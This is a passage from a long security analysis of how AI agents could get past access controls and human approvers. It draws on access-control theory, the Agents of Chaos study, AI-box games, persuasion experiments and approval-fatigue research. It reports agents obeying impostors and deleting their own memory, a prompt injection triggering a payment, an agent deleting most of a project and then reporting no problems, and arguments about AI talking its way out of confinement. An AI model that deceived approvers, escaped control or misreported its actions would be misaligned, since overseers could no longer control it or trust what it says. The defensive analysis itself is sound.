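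Neither company presents its reviewer as a substitute for a fixed limit. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. They add that it offers little protection against an agent that hides its intentions, because the agent could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

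Both companies set a fixed limit on refusals by the reviewer. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI stops Codex after repeated refusals. The limit makes the agent less likely to find wording that would persuade the reviewer, if such wording exists, and counting refusals requires no judgement.

### Agents that hold authority themselves

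When an agent manages a mailbox, it is the control that everyone except its owner must get past to reach the mail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on two weeks in which 20 AI researchers tested six such agents, often by trying to deceive or pressure them. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, access to shared chat servers, and virtual machines on which they could run commands without restriction. They could also rewrite the files that held their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, and it relied almost entirely on its own judgement to tell the owner's requests from a stranger's.

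The agents carried out most of the strangers' requests that did not look harmful, even when the requests did not benefit the owner. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another refused a direct request for its owner's Social Security number but later disclosed the number while answering a different request. In a third case, an agent adopted rules from a document that an outsider could edit, then removed people from the chat server because the document listed them as banned.

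The clearest case of a false identity involved an agent called Ash. After Ash told one researcher that only the owner could authorise certain requests, the researcher posed as the owner. Ash refused because the account's permanent ID was wrong. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. That time, Ash relied on the displayed name and the tone of the messages. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access.

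The second time, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and did not check any further who was writing. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent always has it to compare. That would help, though the model would still make the comparison. If ordinary software had compared the IDs before passing on any command reserved for the owner, the impostor would have failed both times.

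Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to agents having no reliable way to tell who is speaking. An agent's instructions name its owner, but the model can check a claim of identity only against the text it receives. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully.

The study set out to find examples of failure, so it gives no failure rates. It also describes five cases in which agents resisted. One agent refused more than 14 variations on an attempt to pass off ordinary messages as system commands, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Another refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however harmless the researcher made it sound. The agent that had disclosed the Social Security number later refused to alter stored emails, although it had the technical means and the researcher argued at length that it had the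 right to do so.

In another case, a researcher sent the same request to the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, which ran on the same model and served the same owner. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira agreed to stop complying with requests of that kind.

Doug and Mira also received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said a thief had taken over the owner's chat and email accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the owner's chat account, and a thief in control of that account would also have claimed to be the owner. When the sender offered other proof of identity, Doug replied that the sender controlled those methods too. Doug was right, but an owner who really had lost both accounts could not have convinced the agents, because they had no independent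 way to reach their owner.

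## The people whose consent opens a control

According to premise 4, nobody who can open a control, change it or act in the agent's place will do so because of what the agent writes. To judge whether that is true, a company has to find out who those people are, and its organisation chart may not show them all. A help desk worker with no access to a database may be able to reset the login of someone who has it. Computer scientists began studying such indirect routes in the 1970s by asking how access rights can spread from one user to another.

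### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines how the access matrix can change. The matrix is the table of subjects, objects and rights that a reference monitor can consult. In the paper's model, it changes only through commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file add "read" to a friend's cell for that file.

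A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that lacked it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak that right. Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine whether the starting table is safe for every system and every starting table.

Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each cell becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The machine's internal state is another right, held by the subject that represents the cell being read. Each step of the machine becomes a command that deletes a few rights and adds a few others.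 The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine eventually reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will.

The theorem rules out a single test that works for every system, but a particular system may still have its own test. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, although they thought such systems unrealistic. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li) later identified a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard this restricted problem is. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara) calls it a "myth" that the question is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. It gives an algorithm for one well-known scheme of that kind, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input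 size. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) shows that the question is decidable under mild assumptions for NGAC, a current American standard, but its algorithm can take exponential time on the hardest cases.

For persuasion, the most useful part of the 1976 paper is its advice on using the safety test. The owner of a file can always give the right away, so the table will trivially fail any test that includes the owner. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first deleting the owner from the table, along with any other "reliable" subjects who could grant the right but whom the owner trusts not to.

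Deleting these people from the model amounts to assuming premise 4. A company that tests its systems this way learns whether an agent could reach the database without help from anyone the company trusts, but not what would happen if the agent persuaded one of those people to help. To find that out, the company has to put them back into the model and work out whose help would be enough.

### Take, grant and conspiracy

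Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, remarked that folklore is full of "secure" systems that somebody broke within hours. They blamed simple protection rules that can interact in very complicated ways. Their take-grant model avoids the undecidability result by fixing the rules in advance. It represents a system as a graph whose points are subjects, which can act, and objects, which cannot. An arrow from one point to another is labelled with the rights the first holds over the second. Two possible rights, "take" and "grant", allow rights to spread.

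The graph can change in four ways, and only a subject can start a change:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can give itself any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up any of its own rights over y.

In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) defines three more ideas based on these rules. "Can share" is true if some sequence of changes would give a particular party a particular right over a particular target, assuming every subject cooperates fully. If everyone in the graph is a subject, this requires only that somebody already holds the right and that a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects that holder to the recipient.

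One of Snyder's examples shows why that last part works. Ann has the grant right over Carl, so she can give him rights but cannot take any from him. Carl has a right over a file. To get that right, Ann creates a new folder over which she has both take and grant rights, and gives Carl the grant right over it. Carl puts his right to the file into the folder, and Ann takes it out. Ann makes three of the four moves, but the plan fails unless Carl agrees to make his.

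The conditions are more complicated for graphs that include passive objects, but a program can still check them in time proportional to the size of the graph, no matter how many new objects the users might create.

A recipient "can steal" a right if it starts without the right and can get it without any original holder granting that right to anyone. The holders may help in other ways, and Snyder allows for this because a holder "could be duped into participating". If the recipient is a subject, theft is possible exactly when the recipient can get the take right over somebody who holds the right.

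A password reset fits this definition well. If a help desk gives an agent a database administrator's login, the agent in effect acquires the take right over the administrator. It can use every right in the account, although the administrator has granted nothing and may not know about the reset.

"Conspiracy" is the number of subjects who make at least one move, including the one who wants the right. In Ann's case it is two. To find the smallest possible conspiracy, Snyder works out where each subject can place rights and where it can collect them on its own. Two subjects are neighbours if one can pass a right to the other directly or through something they can both reach. The smallest conspiracy is the number of subjects on the shortest path from the recipient to someone who holds the right or can collect it.

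The model does not represent why anyone makes a move. Carl counts once whether Ann bribed him, lied to him or just asked. Persuasion is one way to get the cooperation that "can share" assumes. If an agent wants a right and the others on the path would not otherwise help, the number of parties it has to persuade is the size of the conspiracy minus one.

This way of counting also explains the old rule that no one employee should both prepare and authorise a paycheck. Tan and colleagues repeat the standard reasoning that, once a company separates the two jobs, abuse requires coordination. Two dishonest employees would have to find and trust each other, but an agent can coordinate two deceived employees who act in good faith and never speak to each other. The agent still has to deceive two people, but nobody has to risk approaching a colleague with a dishonest plan.

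### Programs that lend their authority by mistake

Software that nobody appointed as a gatekeeper can also open a control. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

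The compiler failed without any persuasion because it had authority from both the user and the company and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing a name, and the compiler uses that ticket to write the file. A user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there.

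AI agents often have the compiler's problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as a case where the user's row of the access matrix lacks a right, the agent's row has it, and the agent uses that right on the user's behalf. In its example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, and it answers using its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

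*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out three ways an agent differs from Hardy's compiler. Its decisions depend on the text it has read and can vary from one run to the next. Its authority may come through a long chain of people, services and other agents. And the hostile request can arrive as a prompt injection, written by someone who may never use the system. For example, a user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through.

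*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general form, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it. The pattern also occurs outside AI, but language models are especially prone to it because their developers generally do not train them to question a user's authority. If an agent has more access than the people and programs it takes requests from, a company should therefore treat it as a gatekeeper.

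Hardy's remedy works for the compiler because writing a user's debugging file never required the company's authority. It can't work in the same way for an approver or a help desk, whose job is to act for requesters using authority the requesters lack. Somebody therefore has to decide when a request deserves it.

### People as part of the protocol

Engineers usually describe a login or payment system as a protocol, a fixed set of messages that computers exchange. That description leaves out a phone call to the help desk, even if the call is how most people recover their accounts. The security researcher Carl Ellison proposed a wider unit of design, the ceremony. According to the abstract in Shostack + Friends' *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), a ceremony includes people as well as computers, and its messages include what appears on a screen, what one person tells another and any physical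 object that carries data. Designers can analyse a ceremony with variants of the methods they already use for protocols.

A take-grant graph shows that the help desk can hand over an administrator's login. A description of the ceremony would add what the caller tells the desk worker, what the worker sees on the screen, and whether any of that information comes from a source the caller doesn't control. The same questions apply to approval requests. If the approver sees only a summary written by the agent, the approver is relying entirely on information from the agent. A protocol diagram could still show that approval as a signed message from an authorised person, with no visible problem.

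### Counting consents for one database

Suppose an agent has no right to read a customer database. An approver can release the answer to one request at a time. An administrator can change the rules to give the agent standing access, which lets it read the database at any time. A support desk can reset the administrator's login. Each route can be measured by the number of people other than the agent who must act. This is one less than Snyder's conspiracy, which also counts the agent.

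If the agent persuades the approver, it gets approval for one request. If it persuades the administrator, it gets standing access. If it persuades a support desk worker to give it the administrator's login, it can change the rules itself, however careful the administrator is. In each case, the agent needs the consent of only the person it persuades.

Now suppose the company requires a second administrator to agree to any rule change and no longer lets the support desk reset administrators' logins.

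| Route | What the agent gets | Consents before | Consents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver releases a request | One answer | 1 | 1 |
| The administrators change the rules | Standing access | 1 | 2 |
| The support desk resets an administrator's login | Standing access | 1 | Route closed |

The agent needs only one route to succeed, so the protection equals the smallest count over all of them:

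protection = minimum, over all routes, of the number of people who must consent

The reforms raise the number of people who must consent to standing access from one to two. A single answer still needs only one person's consent, because the approver can release it alone. The company could truthfully announce that two administrators must agree to any change in the rules, but a customer whose record is in the database would still depend on one approver. If the approver can release any number of answers, repeated requests could eventually expose much of the database.

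Neither reform alone would have raised the minimum number of people whose consent was needed for standing access. If the company had required a second administrator but left the support desk unchanged, one desk worker could have reset both administrators' logins. If it had restricted the desk but let either administrator act without the other, persuading one administrator would still have been enough. This makes the cost of a single reform hard to justify, since the minimum may not rise until the company has fixed all of the weakest routes.

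The count is also reliable only if the list of routes is complete. Administrators will still lose their passwords, so someone other than the support desk must now be able to restore their logins, and that person belongs in the table. So does anyone who can switch off the requirement for a second administrator. If one person holds both administrators' accounts, the graph shows two subjects but the agent has only one person to persuade. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that in some deployed coding agents the right to answer one permission prompt can amount to the right to change the rules. A company with such a system would have to count its approver as an administrator too, which would reduce the protection for standing access to one again.

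An agent can also get information by a route that no table of rights would show. An analyst who may read the database could copy a record into a chat with the agent, which would then have the information without any change in its rights. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* criticises formal models, including take-grant, for concentrating on authority and neglecting information. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop gives the example of someone being shown a document they have no right to read, and uses a second set of rules to trace how information can move when rights do not. One of these rules covers the analyst, because it lets anyone who can read from one place and write to another pass information between them. For a single record, then, every analyst who can both read the database and message the agent adds a route that needs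 only that analyst's consent.

Bishop also distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which requires both a safe model and software that implements it correctly. Counting consents would not have predicted the escape of OpenAI's test agents, because it resulted from a software failure.

Even a complete and accurate count shows only who could open the control, not how likely they are to do it. Suppose the approver looks up every request in the company's own ticket system and wrongly releases one in a thousand. The two administrators rely on the agent's summary of why it needs access, and the same false summary deceives both of them one time in twenty. An attempt through the administrators is then fifty times as likely to succeed, even though two people have to consent instead of one.

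## How well AI systems persuade people

How often a gatekeeper wrongly says yes depends partly on how persuasive the requester is. Several large experiments have measured how far AI systems can change people's opinions, and a few have measured what AI systems can get people to do. The participants had no duty to refuse anything, so the results may not apply directly to an approver or a help desk.

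### The AI-box games

The worry that an AI might talk its way out of confinement is much older than today's language models. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep such a system in a "box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky thought a vastly intelligent AI would persuade somebody to release it, but the others could not imagine anything it might say that would change their minds. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, $10 for keeping it in the box. One person accepted in March and another in July, when the payment was $20, and both let the AI out.

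After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules. The AI player may lie and use any argument, however unscrupulous, but may not offer the gatekeeper money or anything else outside the game. Tricking the gatekeeper into accidentally typing that the AI is released does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the result unless both agree to say more.

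Several rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper cannot consult a real friend or take a week to think, and the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper asks for. If the AI offers a cure for cancer and the gatekeeper wants to try it on patients first, the AI player says whether it worked. The gatekeeper therefore cannot verify the AI's claims independently. The rules also give one person sole authority over the release. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI in a badly secured building might persuade a night janitor with a phone, but he left such indirect routes out of the game.

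Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. Another player, Tuxedage, reported winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper (*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*). Tuxedage also lost two games as the AI against the highest bidders among people who wanted to play, one of whom agreed to pay $300 to play and $750 if the AI won. Across both players' games for large sums, the AI won one out of five. Gatekeepers may hold out harder when money is at stake, but the players also differed. Yudkowsky's first two opponents sincerely believed that no argument could move them, while the later ones were mostly curious.

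Nobody has published transcripts of Yudkowsky's games. Yudkowsky said he kept them secret because people who learned what had worked would say it could never have worked on them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would also move an employee at work, or to something peculiar to a game between enthusiasts. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They disprove the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to say no will change their mind in a text chat, but they don't show how often it happens, and the persuader in every game was a human.

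### Must a useful system be able to persuade?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more general argument. Chalmers considered running an advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that the idea defeats itself:

1. A system that has no effect on people is no use to them. At the very least they must be able to observe it.
2. Observing it lets information out, and the information affects whoever receives it.
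3. The people who built the simulated world will have some way of giving the system more access, because many of its benefits depend on that.
4. A system that knows about these people can therefore try to win its release by what it shows them, for example by describing the diseases it could cure.
5. A system far more intelligent than people could work out which message would succeed. If it wanted to get out, it would.

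The first four steps apply to an ordinary refund agent, which is useless unless it can propose a refund to somebody. The fifth step is an assumption about ability, and Chalmers cited the AI-box games as evidence for it.

Chalmers proposed restricting what the system learns as well as what it sends out, since an AI that knows little about people would find it harder to persuade them. This doesn't help with language models, which are trained largely on human writing. Chalmers still thought confinement was worth trying with early, weaker systems. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied with a more secure way of confining an AI, which might delay the harm while still letting people benefit. Yampolskiy would never release the system, even if it seemed benign, whereas Chalmers expected somebody to build an unconfined one eventually and preferred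 that the first of them be benign.

Another reply, from security theory, is that the agent's free text doesn't have to reach the person who can loosen the control, although Chalmers's argument shows that information has to reach somebody. The refund agent can do much of its job by sending an order number and an amount, and the employee who reads its explanations doesn't need to be able to raise the cap.

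### AI against debate champions

In May 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that chatbots persuaded voters better than campaign videos made by people. Less than a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

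*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger competition than an advertisement. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. Software assigned participants at random to a human or an AI and did not tell them which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

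The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Professional canvassers also took part, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

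| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. This is the study's closest equivalent to a gatekeeper reversing a refusal, although changing sides had no consequences for these people.

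The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, this number predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. An approver therefore probably can't learn much about whether an agent's claims are true from how honest it sounds.

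The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for this charity. Compared with the control group, they raised donations by 6.6 pence per person. The AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The June version of the paper put it at nearly three times.)

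Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36 to 42% of an older model's effect remained after a month.

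The fading of persuasion matters a great deal to a political campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until election day. It does much less to protect a company that relies on employees to approve payments and access. An approver has to stay persuaded only long enough to release a payment, and a new access permission stays in force even after the administrator who granted it has forgotten why.

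### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in all these experiments were paid to talk to a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

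Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. This is a different measure from the 0-to-100 ratings above, so the open conversation was not necessarily more persuasive than the debaters' AI opponent. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy, so its small effect may be due as much to a lack of opportunities as to the weakness of subtle arguments.

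Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through open persuasion. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that despite impressive studies, there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

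These are good arguments about voters, but they apply less well to approvers. An approver is paid to deal with the request and can't just close the window as a voter can, so the agent gets the attention that a political campaign struggles to get. If anything, the open conversation is the better guide to an approver's position, because the agent openly asks for something and the approver has to respond.

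The format of the request still matters. An approver may spend ten seconds on it instead of 14 minutes, and may see only a short form, with nobody to talk to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. An agent that can answer the approver's objections therefore probably has a better chance of approval than one that can only submit a form. The objections are still useful, but it may be better for the approver to discuss them with someone other than the agent.

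### From donors to gatekeepers

There is direct evidence that AI systems can change what people do as well as what they think. Besides the donations, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects when models asked people to sign real petitions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments with 2,012 people and found that a conversational agent could steer which e-book they chose to receive. But nobody can calculate the effect on behaviour from the effect on opinion, or the reverse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the earlier work on political actions showed that the two can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information, which work well on opinions, do less to produce political action. The 13-point shift in opinion therefore doesn't imply a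 13-point rise in wrongful approvals.

There is much weaker evidence that AI systems can persuade people to do something forbidden. None of the experiments described here asked participants to do anything they were supposed to refuse. Someone who gives 40 pence of their own money to charity breaks no rule and may feel good about it, while a help desk worker who resets the wrong person's password breaks a rule, gives away something that belongs to somebody else and may lose their job. The AI-box gatekeepers did start out determined to refuse, but they were talking to a human, and most of them risked only money they had agreed to risk.

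Phishing tests more closely resemble an agent trying to talk its way past a control. Researchers send deceptive messages and count how many recipients click a link or give up a password, which employees are usually not supposed to do. But people who click often don't notice that they are making a decision, whereas a gatekeeper knows that somebody is asking for access.

Help desks also take requests by phone. In *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive*, Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed politics live with about 4,300 American adults. Male-sounding and female-sounding callers were about equally persuasive. AI systems can evidently hold such conversations with thousands of people. But the people who answered had no account to protect or procedure to follow, so the experiment does not show how a support worker would respond.

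A gatekeeper may also be trained and suspicious, and the evidence on suspicion is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested showing people, before the conversation, a card that said the chatbot was trying to persuade them and gave its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 political issues tested. A plain label had only a small effect.

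People may sometimes be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind, and they changed their own minds more. An approver, however, can refuse a request without winning the argument.

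Knowing the requester's goal is therefore probably more useful to a gatekeeper than knowing what the requester is. An honest agent usually states its goal in the request. After a prompt injection, the agent states what it wants to do, but not that a stranger's planted text is the reason. It may not have recognised the text as hostile, so the gatekeeper cannot rely on it to give the warning that helped people in the experiment.

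Expertise helped only a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Most attempts to get past a gatekeeper would involve some deception about facts. People in the experiments could not tell true claims from false ones by reading them, but a gatekeeper can check records, which is a better defence than general knowledge. A database can show whether a manager approved a $1,200 refund, although it could not settle a matter of judgement such as whether Britain should adopt some policy.

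The experiments also don't show whether an agent would try to persuade people without being told to, because their models had instructions to persuade. Even with those instructions, a model might decline to campaign for a tax policy and offer a balanced comparison instead, so *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had to check for refusals. The results show what models can do when somebody, such as an attacker who has taken control of an agent, wants them to persuade.

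The last difference favours the agent. A canvasser can hold only so many conversations in a day, while an agent can ask a great many people, or the same person a great many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and one attempt does not affect the next, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a gatekeeper wrongly agrees one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one wrongful approval after 100 independent attempts is 63%.

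Real attempts are not independent. An attacker may learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, or the people refusing may become suspicious and warn their colleagues, which makes them less likely to succeed. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic reported allow a rough comparison, although the target was a model. From their single-attempt success rate, the formula predicts 9.5% after 100 attempts, well above the 5 to 6% that Anthropic found, even though the attackers could adapt. The covert chatbot is a small piece of evidence that repetition alone does little to persuade people, since eight weeks of it moved opinion by one point. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question still to study.

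An agent may not need to persuade anyone. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through even though nobody had argued for them.

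## People who approve single actions

When an agent tries to do something that needs permission, the software that runs it pauses and shows somebody a request. That person is an approver, like the shop's supervisor. A developer, for example, might see a command, the question "Run this?" and two buttons. If the developer allows it, the software runs the command. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal and usually looks for another way to finish the task.

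Approvers let harmful actions through for three main reasons. Some believe a false account of what the action is for. Some have answered so many requests that they no longer read them. Others read the request but cannot tell from the screen what the action will do. These problems need different remedies, since a clearer screen won't help people who have stopped reading, and sending fewer requests won't expose a false account. Only the false account involves persuasion, but an attacker who has planted a prompt injection can benefit from any of the three.

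### Too many requests

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 105 of the reports, the way users reviewed the agents' requests contributed to the misuse. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to act without asking, in 31 the requests gave users too little information to decide, and some reports involved both.

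The software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's own mistakes to 168, so user review was the least common of the three sources of trouble. People rarely post when nothing goes wrong, so the reports can't show how often agents do damage. They are more useful for showing why people stop approving actions one by one. A single session can produce hundreds of approval requests, and the users who switched them off accepted the risk to avoid answering them all.

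Some users loosened a control for one job, and this caused problems later. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user made the decision for a sensible reason, and there is no sign in the report that anyone argued for the change. Permission to delete only the duplicates would have prevented the loss.

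Repeated requests can also weaken an infrastructure-level control. When a command fails inside a sandbox, many coding tools ask the user whether to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that a stream of these requests pushes users to turn the sandbox off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how products reduce the number of requests. Every method either let the agent do more without asking or relied on a correctly configured sandbox. An approver who chooses an option such as "don't ask again" also acts as an administrator, probably without noticing.

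Developers who carefully review an agent's code are often less careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

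Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, possibly because people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also face more requests. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between the two kinds of review.

Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more. Some of these users may have decided that watching the agent work is a better use of their attention than answering its questions. Watching can help correct a long task that is drifting off course, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database after a single command.

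In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people who monitor automated systems and concluded that they check less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not prevent it. People who approve an agent's actions are particularly prone to this, because people give work to an agent so that they can do something else.

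A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent deserves them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that gave an agent wider permissions because of such a record could be relying on approvals that people gave only because they were tired.

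### Requests that don't show the consequence

Even an approver with plenty of time may not be able to tell what a request will do. Some products show only "Allow this action?" with no context, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes as leaving the user essentially guessing. Showing the full command does not always solve this. A request to run a project's setup file looks routine, but the approver sees only the file's name, and approving the request permits whatever code the file contains.

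The agent may also fail to recognize that an action is harmful. In 68% of the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. An approver who asks the agent whether an action is safe, or whether the last one went well, can therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

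*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the harmful step came earlier. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Nothing on the screen shows that sending it would break the user's totals-only rule.

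The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the next added the exact details of what would run. The third also showed the user's original rule and a log of the agent's actions so far. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor, and it identified the log entries that supported this.

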